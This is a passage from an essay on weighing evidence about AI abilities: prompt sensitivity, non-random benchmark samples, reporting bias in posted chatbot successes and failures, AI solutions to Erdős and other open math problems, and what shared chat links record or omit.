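Ball and colleagues conclude that performance varies too much between wordings for a yes-or-no answer to whether language models can count. That is right if the question is whether they count reliably. But GPT-4 counted short lists correctly far more often than guessing would allow, which shows that it had some ability to count. The percentages are out of date, and the prompts asked for an answer directly, without encouraging the model to work through the list.

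### Rewording questions for newer models

Some later models are still sensitive to small changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases, none of which should change the right answer. Among changes to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, the most damaging lowered Claude's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7.

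These figures overstate the typical effect because they take the worst change of each type. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and current models may do better. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance. They attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results to the changes, but describe such estimates as upper bounds. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt can mistake chance for an effect of the prompt. Separating the effect of wording from chance takes several attempts at each of several wordings.

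Messing (2026) found that wording had much less effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the score, and wording for less than 3%. Messing also found that, for the same budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then wordings.

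A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on the systems' accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. A stable benchmark average is therefore little help in judging whether the answer in a single posted chat would change if the question were reworded.

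### A claim that models cannot reason

The fixed-effect fallacy can also affect claims that a model lacks an ability. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study, took 100 grade-school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the study concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. There are 5,000 variants but only 100 underlying problems, so the researchers used a statistical model that lets each problem have its own difficulty. With this method, only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers allowed for this, the change was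 no longer significant for four of the eight. Those four may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than reasoning.

A drop that isn't significant in one model could still be real, and a drop in most models looks more convincing than a drop in one. But the models all answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, many models would show a drop. Długosz and colleagues have good reason to reject the sweeping conclusion, although they have not shown that the models can reason. All 20 models were small, and none was recent.

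### Questions that nobody drew at random

The variance formula assumes that the tester drew the questions at random from a larger pool. Miller calls this pool "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and for most benchmarks it does not exist. People choose questions because they are interesting, difficult, easy to grade or close at hand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using cases that are easy to get. A critic can therefore object that the error bar describes an imagined population. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues more broadly that benchmark scores rarely give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks.

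A narrower claim can meet the objection. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider range of similar questions. A claim about benchmark accuracy doesn't require imagining a larger population of questions, and only the within-question variance matters. Wang points out that people sometimes care only about the particular questions asked, as with a famous open problem or a driving test whose questions are public. Someone who wanted to know whether the Jacobian conjecture was true, for example, didn't need a representative sample of conjectures.

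Most people who cite a benchmark want to generalise beyond its questions. For them, the error bar is best treated as the minimum uncertainty, because it estimates only how much the score would change if someone collected another set of questions in the same way. If that change alone could reverse the order of two models, the benchmark cannot show which has more of the general ability.

The error bar does not include bias in how people chose the questions, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of the requests it receives, but failures are twice as likely as successes to end up in the test. As the sample grows, the score will settle near 43% and the error bar will shrink around that wrong figure. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a similar imbalance and found a bias about as large as in a typical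 online survey of volunteers. It notes that nobody can detect such a bias from the graded answers alone, and recommends random sampling from a defined population.

A company that wants to know how well a model handles its customers' requests could test it on a random sample of last month's requests. Nobody has a complete list of questions that require "reasoning" or "mathematical ability" to sample from. Ball and colleagues sampled at random from a defined population, but it was a narrow one, made up only of lists of mangoes and peaches.

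## How choosing what to show changes its value as evidence

Most people see model outputs in posts, news stories and company announcements. These outputs are a *convenience sample*, which means they were easy to get and were not drawn at random from a defined population. People also choose what to post, so some kinds of result are more likely to become public than others. This distortion is called *reporting bias*. To correct for it, a reader needs the *denominator*, the total number of attempts and problems that the reported successes came from.

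### One success chosen from many attempts

If someone makes one attempt and would report the result either way, a success favours a 50% success rate over a 1% rate by a likelihood ratio of 50. Suppose instead that she makes *N* independent attempts and posts a success if she gets one. The probability that she has a success to post is then pass@k with *k* equal to *N*, or 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The likelihood ratio between two possible success rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, is therefore

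$$\frac{1-(1-p_1)^N}{1-(1-p_2)^N}$$

| Attempts | Chance of a success to post at a 50% rate | Chance at a 1% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.00004 |

The posted chat could be identical in all four cases. The ratio never drops below 1, so a chosen success is never evidence for the lower rate, but one chosen from a thousand attempts is barely evidence for the higher rate.

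Readers usually don't know *N*, and even a slight suspicion that it is large greatly weakens the evidence from a posted success. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the poster tried once and a 10% chance that she tried 100 times. The chance of a post is then 55% at the higher success rate and about 7% at the lower one, so the ratio falls from 50 to less than 8. If the model is weak, most posted successes will come from people who tried many times.

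Knowing how many attempts succeeded is much more useful than knowing *N* alone. If the poster says that she made 100 attempts and shows one success, the ratio is still 1.6 in favour of the 50% rate. If she adds that the other 99 failed, the evidence favours the 1% rate, because a model with that rate gets exactly one success in 100 attempts 37% of the time, whereas a model with a 50% rate practically never does.

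### Many people trying once

The *N* attempts can also come from *N* different people. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot the same riddle once, and those who get the right answer post it. If the chatbot has a 1% chance of solving the riddle each time, about ten people will get the right answer, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. Each of the ten can truthfully write that the chatbot solved the riddle on the first try.

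For each of those ten people, the likelihood ratio is still 50, because they made one attempt and would have known if it had failed. For a stranger who sees one of the posts because it spread, the ratio is close to 1. The stranger would learn more by asking the chatbot the riddle once and counting the result, right or wrong.

As with a biased choice of benchmark questions, a larger sample doesn't help. If people are *r* times as likely to post a success as a failure, the odds of success among the posts are

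$$r \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and successes are 100 times as likely to be posted as failures, about half the posts will show a success, however many posts there are.

The absence of reported successes can be more informative than their presence. If a thousand people have tried something and would have been glad to post a success, but none has, the success rate is probably well below 1%. This inference holds only if people really have tried, which is often hard to know.

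### Stopping at the first success

Someone who keeps opening new chats until one works, and posts only that one, will have a success to show at any success rate above zero. With no limit on attempts, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In practice people give up eventually, and the formula applies with their limit as *N*.

Stopping early does little harm if the person also reports the failures. A first success on attempt *k* has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*p*. A first success on the third attempt favours the 50% rate over the 1% rate by about 13 to 1, while one on the seventh slightly favours the 1% rate.

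Even when every attempt up to the first success is reported, dividing one by the number of attempts overestimates the success rate on average. The average estimate is −*p* ln *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets an average estimate of 26%. This happens because a success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, which is 90 percentage points too high, while a long run of failures can make the estimate less than 10 points too low.

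### Failures that spread because they are funny

The same calculation applies to failures. A model that succeeds at a simple task 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. If 10,000 people each try the task once, about 100 will see a wrong answer. People post a chatbot's blunders because they are funny or because they support an argument that the technology is overrated.

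A wrong answer on someone's only attempt is 50 times as likely if the model's success rate is 50% as if it is 99%. If someone makes 100 attempts and picks out a wrong answer to show, that answer is much weaker evidence of the lower rate, because they would be only 1.6 times as likely to find one. Mistakes on easy questions are also funnier than mistakes on hard ones, so the failures people share may come disproportionately from tasks the model usually gets right.

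Admirers and critics of a popular chatbot can therefore both find as many genuine examples as they want. How many of each kind circulate depends partly on the chatbot's success rate, but also on how many people tried and what they enjoy sharing.

### Tao's account of reporting bias

In mathematics, people can often verify a reported success, so the debate is mainly about failures that go unreported. In a January post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) called reporting bias one of the biggest obstacles to estimating how often AI tools succeed. People who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and if they do, the news is less likely to spread. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he describes the models' record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

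Tao (2026) returned to the subject in August in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He restated the claim that AI can do research mathematics with "some" in place of every detail, so that some tools will accomplish some tasks, at some expense and with some supervision, with some non-trivial success rate. People who disagree about whether "AI can do mathematics" may be filling in these details differently. A published success gives only a few of them, because people often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much humans helped, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

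In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the report on a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add another gap to Tao's list: nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. A reader therefore can't tell whether the model in the headline is the only one that could have found the result or just the first one somebody tried.

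### A database that keeps the failures

Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and more than 600 of them were open in January 2026. Anyone can give one to a chatbot, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that nobody can therefore say how many people have tried, on which problems, or with which models.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set out to record the failures as well as the successes. Tao praised their database in his January post and put the true success rate at "a percentage point or two". For 600 problems, that would be 6 to 12 solutions, a number he found impressive. But the solved problems were overwhelmingly among the easier ones, and he saw no sign that the typical Erdős problem was within reach.

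The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the database alongside a new success on problem 281. A reader who saw only the success might have guessed that the model solved such problems regularly. Because the successes were mostly on easier problems, the model probably had a good chance on a few problems and almost no chance on the rest.

The database also has limits. According to its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model's output claimed a solution. Reviewers can then add a label, such as "incorrect", "known" for a result that already existed, or "technicality" for an answer that misses the intended problem. Outside contributors can also submit attempts, which will reintroduce reporting bias if they submit mostly successes.

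### Counting from the first problem to the last

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published a fuller count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

| Stage | Number | Share of all 700 |
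|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed its own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and that version was often trivial. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. Finding those earlier solutions took longer than checking the mathematics and reduced the number of new results from nine to five. The mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected, so the agent may have solved a few more.

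A company could have announced "63 correct solutions to open problems" from this experiment without writing anything false. Feng and colleagues prominently reported the full figures on Tao's advice. They also observe that people who argue that AI is accelerating science often present only the cases where it saved time. Those cases leave out the hours experts spend rejecting wrong answers. In this project, 137 of the 200 answers that experts could grade were wrong.

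Some full counts are higher. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeated variation and selection, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. An agent that Adamczewski and Bloom describe resolved nine of 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which it had unambiguously resolved. The two rates, 34% and 2.5%, differ mainly because slightly improving a known bound is usually easier than settling a conjecture.

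### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An unreleased model had produced new results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs were in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI called the advances "a selection of ten results" and did not say how many problems it had tried.

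Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on the same day that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. He took the company's figure of roughly $2,000 to be the cost of each solution, but OpenAI gave it as the cost of finding all ten.

Three weeks later the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. He wasn't sure how close his source was to the project, but the number was in the range he expected. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, used it to calculate a success rate of about 2%. He thought this much less impressive than an announcement that OpenAI had shown its model one particular problem and got a major advance.

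If a company names one famous problem in advance and reports the result either way, *N* is 1 and a success keeps its full value as evidence. If the company had named these ten problems in advance and solved them all, the 95% interval for its success rate on such problems would be 69% to 100%. If the same ten proofs were its only successes out of 500, the interval would be about 1% to 4%.

The 2% figure relies on a rumour, and it could be wrong even if the rumour is right. A commenter on Persiflage's post had heard that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results. If so, the company solved more problems than the ten it chose to publish.

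The cost per solution also depends on whether unsolved problems are counted. If all 500 problems had cost $200 each, as the ten solved ones did, the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The actual figure could be higher, since a model may work longer on a problem it cannot solve.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published far more results, and this time it said how many problems it had given the model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI put the total at about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9.3% of them.

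This number shows that the model made progress on a substantial minority of a long list of open problems. A mathematician deciding whether to give such a model a similar problem could start from odds of roughly one in ten. TechSpot points out that the release is also a broader test than OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That solution came from a single effort that used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

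The 9.3% is still not a clean success rate, partly because not all of the 372 results are full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234 problems, or 5.9%. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

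The effort behind each result also varied. OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These figures make it unlikely that most of the successes needed enormous searches. But they describe only the successes, and a success rate also depends on how many attempts the model made at the problems it didn't solve. At least one major result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computing than the others.

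The results were also not independent. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and with it a construction that the other two used. A simple 95% interval for 372 successes in 4,000 independent trials runs from 8.4% to 10.2%, but it doesn't account for these links or for how OpenAI chose the problems. A list with more easy problems would have given a higher percentage for the same model. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The later rate doesn't show that the model had become worse, because the two lists may have differed in difficulty.

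For the same reason, the rise from 1 or 2% in January to 9.3% in October does not measure how much AI had improved. The problems, the tools and the definition of success all changed. What the models solved is better evidence of improvement. In January, the experts working with Feng and colleagues judged that none of Aletheia's five new solutions was worth a research paper by itself. In October, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told his followers that a human who had produced the Riemann result would certainly win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

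The January rate also went out of date quickly. In August, Epoch AI (2026) selected 68 especially hard and interesting open Erdős problems for its benchmark. By late October, less than three months later, it listed solutions to a quarter of them (17). The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it isn't a success rate for any model.

### Why a proof survives its failures

A proof is just as valid after 4,000 failed attempts as after none, so the failures don't affect whether the theorem is true. Tao makes a related point in his essay, that a formally verified proof is correct regardless of its author's reputation or diligence. *Scientific American*, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), called the results already verified in Lean "all but certain to be correct".

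This makes mathematics unlike most of science. Suppose researchers test 20 useless drugs and announce any that passes a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. There is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work, so a reader needs to know about the other 19 before believing the announcement. Each extra drug trial adds another chance of a false result, but extra attempts at a proof don't if a proof checker judges them.

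A proof checker cannot check whether the theorem is the one people cared about, and this matters more in a long search. A model that tries 700 problems will find those with a mistake in the wording, those solved decades ago in a footnote, and those nobody had seriously tried. Tao describes this as a selection effect in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. AI tools make it easy to work through long lists, so they do well on obscure problems, which often have simple solutions. A report that AI solved an open problem may therefore be true even if the problem was not hard.

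Selective reporting is less of a concern when the problems are well known. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress because its problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. But he and Adamczewski make an exception for a few, including problems 146 and 183, which OpenAI solved in its August release. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on those problems, so they were clearly hard before any model tried them, and unreported failures on other problems don't change that.

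### Which claims selection damages

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the best mathematical results by AI "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, and adds that it is hard to tell how common such results are. Other kinds of output can likewise show that a result is possible without showing how common it is.

| Claim | Effect of showing a chosen success | Effect of showing a chosen failure |
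|---|---|---|
| This output is correct | None, if the check is sound | None |
| Existence claim | Still supports it, if luck is very unlikely | Hardly counts against it |
| Reliability claim | Gives it almost no support | Refutes only a claim that the model never fails |
| Absence claim | Still refutes it, if luck is very unlikely | Gives it almost no support |
| Comparison claim | Depends on how many attempts each model had | Depends on how many attempts each model had |

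The condition about luck must account for the number of attempts. If a guess succeeds once in a million attempts, 1,000 guesses have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a success. A model with a 10% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. A success chosen from 1,000 attempts therefore still favours ability over guessing by about 1,000 to 1, compared with 100,000 to 1 for an unselected one. On a question with four options, a guesser will almost always get at least one correct answer in 20 attempts, so a success chosen from those attempts is almost worthless as evidence of ability.

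Announcements can mislead in the same way as charts that mix single attempts with the best of many. A company that makes 500 attempts with a model that has a 1% success rate has a 99% chance of getting at least one success to show. A rival that makes ten attempts with a model that has a 10% success rate has only a 65% chance.

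## What a shared chat link records and what it leaves out

People can share a chatbot's answer by posting a screenshot or a *shared link*, which opens a stored copy of all or part of the conversation. A link is better evidence that the chatbot wrote the answer, and it usually shows the question too. But it doesn't show how many other chats the person who shared it ran, so they could have picked the answer from many attempts as easily as with a screenshot.

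### Links and screenshots

Screenshots are easy to fake because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and then capture it. A shared link opens a page on the chatbot company's website. According to OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*, the maker of a ChatGPT link can change its title, show or hide their name, or delete the link. The page doesn't mention any way to rewrite the chatbot's answer, so a working link is good evidence that ChatGPT produced the text. Readers have to open the link themselves and check that the address belongs to the company, because a screenshot of a shared page can also be faked.

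Some shared chat links, like cropped screenshots, can leave out the question. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that users can share a single response, and that the link may then omit the rest of the conversation. The missing part could contain the solution, a series of corrections, or an instruction to give a particular answer whatever the question.

A link to a whole conversation from a personal ChatGPT account shows only the messages that existed when the link was created or last updated. Two readers who open it on different days may see different amounts of the conversation if its maker updates it in between. Deleting the original conversation or the account also deletes the link, so later readers can't check the conversation. A dead link is weak evidence that its maker had something to hide, because people delete old chats for many reasons.

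Links from company and school accounts open only for members of the same workspace, so they are of little use as public evidence. OpenAI's documentation is also inconsistent about whether these links include messages added after sharing. According to the general page, they can, but the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* states that later messages are left out until someone updates the link.

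### Instructions and memories that readers can't see

People who open a shared ChatGPT link do not see the user's *custom instructions*, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. These are directions that a user writes once and the app applies to every chat. They can be up to 1,500 characters long on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans. A user could write an instruction to call every logic puzzle unsolvable, ask about an easy one, and share the answer as if it were an ordinary mistake. Changes take effect immediately, even in existing chats, so the user could apply the instruction to one message and remove it before the next.

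In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, an older thread on OpenAI's community forum, people discussed whether hidden custom instructions could explain what ChatGPT had written in a shared chat. The chat, linked from a Turkish website, showed ChatGPT suddenly producing a racist insult while helping to debug code, then denying it. One reply said that a shared chat has a notice at the top if it used custom instructions, and that this chat had no such notice. If so, the link was evidence both that ChatGPT wrote the insult and that no hidden instruction had asked for it. OpenAI's current page on custom instructions doesn't mention a notice, so the lack of one in a newer link is weak evidence that the chat used no custom instructions.

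ChatGPT's answers can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The account's owner may see a list of these sources below a response, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. Shared links leave the list out, so their readers can't tell whether an earlier chat supplied part of the answer.

Even the people who had the chats may be unable to tell why the answers differed. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a developer could use the API to make an OpenAI model reason more. One was told no and the other yes. The difference could have come from the wording, the custom instructions, the chat history or chance.

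### Edits, repeated answers and model settings

Chat apps commonly let users reword and resend a question or ask for another answer to it. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages on sharing say whether a shared link reveals that a user did either. If the stored copy contains only the final version, someone could request 20 answers to an opening question, keep the correct one on screen, and share what looks like a first try.

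The same help pages don't state whether viewers can see the model version or the reasoning level. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links and listed what they could extract. They got the model version from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok pages, but not from Claude or Perplexity pages. Only ChatGPT and Grok pages gave the time of each message. The list has no field for the reasoning level. They used a program to read the pages' code, so an ordinary reader may see less than they did, and the pages may have changed since collection ended in October 2025.

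A visible model name can still be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them.

Whether a model answers correctly can depend on its reasoning setting. In early 2026 people passed around a puzzle in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks tried a version on several GPT models. All of them failed with reasoning off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. So for most of these models, a user could have shared a genuine link to a right answer or a wrong one.

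### Links from Claude and Gemini

The details in the table come from OpenAI's pages, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, and an older version of Google's help page for Gemini, so the Gemini column may be out of date.

| | ChatGPT (personal account) | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a link covers | A whole chat or one response | The chat up to the moment of sharing | A whole chat or one prompt with its response |
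| Later messages | Left out unless the maker updates the link | Left out unless the maker updates the snapshot | Left out |
| Uploaded files | Can appear | Left out | Images appear |
| Viewers can continue the chat | Yes, in a private copy | No | Usually |
| How long it lasts | Until deletion | Until the maker turns it off | Six months by default |

When a Claude user attaches a document and asks about it, a viewer of the shared chat sees the answer but not the document, and so can't tell whether the document contained the solution. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, a link also hides the raw data Claude retrieves from some connected tools. Gemini users can build customised versions called Gems. A link to a chat with a Gem includes the Gem's name, but the user decides whether to include its instructions.

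### Rerunning a shared prompt

Continuing a shared ChatGPT or Gemini chat is the easiest way to test it, but this is not an independent attempt, because the model can repeat the earlier answer. If ten people each continue a copy of the same chat, they get ten continuations of one attempt. The earlier text can also make the model perform worse. Yan and colleagues cite research in which leading models often got "lost" as users refined their instructions over several messages.

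A proper rerun uses a new chat and the exact original prompt, with the same model, reasoning level, tools and files. ChatGPT users can choose "Unpersonalized" in a temporary chat before the first message to exclude memories, custom instructions and plugins. Gemini's temporary chats also exclude personalised responses, Gems and connected apps, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Several reruns, all counted, are better than one because a single rerun adds only one more attempt.

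Rerunning a shared prompt under default settings may not reproduce the poster's conditions. If the original answer depended on custom instructions, only the poster can supply them. Long conversations are even harder to repeat, because the model's first reply will probably differ from the one in the link, and the poster's second message may then make no sense.

Rerunning a viral example such as the car wash puzzle can show whether a model answers it consistently. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave the puzzle to each model once and then ten more times, with no system prompt and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, by felix089, reports that 11 models were right on the single run, but only five of those were right consistently. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten reruns. If its true success rate was 70%, two people who each asked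 it once would get different answers 42% of the time. The rate in the ChatGPT app might be different, because the app adds its own system prompt and lets the model answer freely.

### When the product has changed

In August 2025 the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which the newly released GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" contains three b's. In *Blueberry Hill* (Healy, 2025), he adds that one of his students tried it and got the correct answer. The student's result shows that GPT-5 didn't always get this wrong, but it doesn't cast doubt on Healy's exchange. GPT-5's router may have sent the two questions to different models, or the difference may have been due to chance.

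Other people suggested ways to reword the prompt. Healy wasn't impressed, because companies sell these models as experts that anyone can question in ordinary language. He was right that success with a special prompt doesn't answer a complaint about ordinary prompts. But his complaint was about reliability, and one exchange can't show how often the error occurred.

Anyone who asks ChatGPT about blueberries now is testing a later model. A correct answer would not show that Healy invented the exchange, and would be only weak evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem, since the old version was sometimes right too. The same caution applies to an old success that nobody can repeat. If ten new attempts all fail, the current version's success rate under those conditions is probably below 31%, but the version in the link could have had a much higher rate. The original poster might also have been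 lucky, chosen the best of many chats, or had helpful instructions switched on.

If the API still offers the old version, rerunning the prompt there rules out one of these explanations. Two people can also have access to different models on the same day. According to OpenAI's release notes for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations.

### The dispute over how Claude found the Jacobian counterexample

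Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a post on X, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. Some people also wanted to know how Claude Fable had found it, which the formula didn't show. The result led people to exchange links about the conversation with Claude Fable, which they had never seen.

On the discussion site Hacker News, j2kun posted a link to a chat in which Claude claimed that the idea almost certainly came from an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, built from ratios of polynomials. The link is good evidence that Claude gave this explanation when asked, but it doesn't record the discovery, because a new chat has no access to the original one. The explanation could still be right, and mathematicians can compare the two formulas. Someone replying to j2kun pointed out a remaining gap between Vitushkin's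 example and a real counterexample, and complained that Alpöge and Mathew had not shared their conversation, so nobody could tell whether their prompt had included Vitushkin's example.

In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, another Hacker News user, SonOfLilit, tried to reconstruct the discovery. SonOfLilit showed one Claude Fable chat the known answer and asked it to write a prompt that would lead to the answer without giving it away. A second chat, which had not seen the answer, then tried the prompt. SonOfLilit had the first chat add hints if the second chat failed and remove some if it succeeded. The final prompt's hints included working in three dimensions, looking for a map that sends three inputs to each output, and building it from two simpler functions.

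SonOfLilit then shared a link to what the post called a successful run. The run supports the claim that Fable can derive the counterexample from a detailed prompt written by someone who already knew the answer. It doesn't show that Fable would find the counterexample from the bare question, or that the original run followed the same path. It also doesn't give a success rate, even for this prompt, because it is a single success that came after the hints had been adjusted in response to failures. SonOfLilit described this process openly, but a reader who followed only the link would have missed much of it.

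A link to the original conversation would have shown what Alpöge and Mathew typed, and so how much they helped the model in that chat. It would not have shown whether earlier chats had failed, and it might not have shown the model's full working, which SonOfLilit notes that Anthropic hides. Claude links used to reveal more. Yan and colleagues extracted blocks of the model's thinking from the links they collected.

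### Collections of shared chats

Researchers have gathered shared conversations into large datasets. An early one, ShareGPT, contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to post. Yan and colleagues built another, ShareChat, from links they found by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. They compare both datasets with WildChat, whose users let researchers keep the logs in return for free access to ChatGPT, and with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains chats from a public demonstration site.

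| Collection | Conversations | Average turns | How chats entered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | Users chose to share them |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.6 | Users chose to share them |
| WildChat | 3.2 million | 1.6 | Automatic logging, with consent |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | 2.0 | Automatic logging |

The shared chats are longer on average, perhaps because people are more likely to share a productive conversation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that users probably share chats they consider appropriate or valuable. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. But the figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users did not choose which chats to share, was 3.08%, so the low rate in ShareChat may have little to do with selection.

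People who share a chat link do not always intend to publish the chat. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an option that let search engines find shared chats. Willison reports that people had used it to make extremely private conversations discoverable, and OpenAI said it gave users too many chances to share things by accident. A collection of links therefore includes both chats that people wanted to show off and some that they meant only for a friend.

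Yan and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether chatbots had fully addressed their users' requests in shared chats, and the success rates were 88% for Claude, 83% for ChatGPT, 77% for Gemini and 67% for Perplexity. These percentages aren't a sound basis for comparing the models. The judge assessed whether an answer met the request, not whether it was correct. Claude's figure comes from fewer than 1,000 conversations, and the platforms' users wanted different things. About 63% of requests to Perplexity were for information, compared with 34% for ChatGPT. The most serious problem is that nobody knows how many unsatisfactory chats people decided not to share.

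Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found that ShareChat users questioned or disputed 30.3% of claims and recommendations, compared with 25.2% for WildChat users. This may be because people are more likely to share a chat that contains an argument, but the two collections also contain different models and platforms, which could explain the difference. Neither rate necessarily holds for chatbot users in general.

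Stored conversations can also lack basic information about how they were produced. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) collects more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, but gives the model's name and the date only where the original source recorded them. These collections are still a good source of questions that people really ask. A researcher can rerun the prompts on a known model and count every result, so that flattering answers are no longer picked out. The questions themselves are still a selected sample.

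## Tests that fix the problems and attempts in advance

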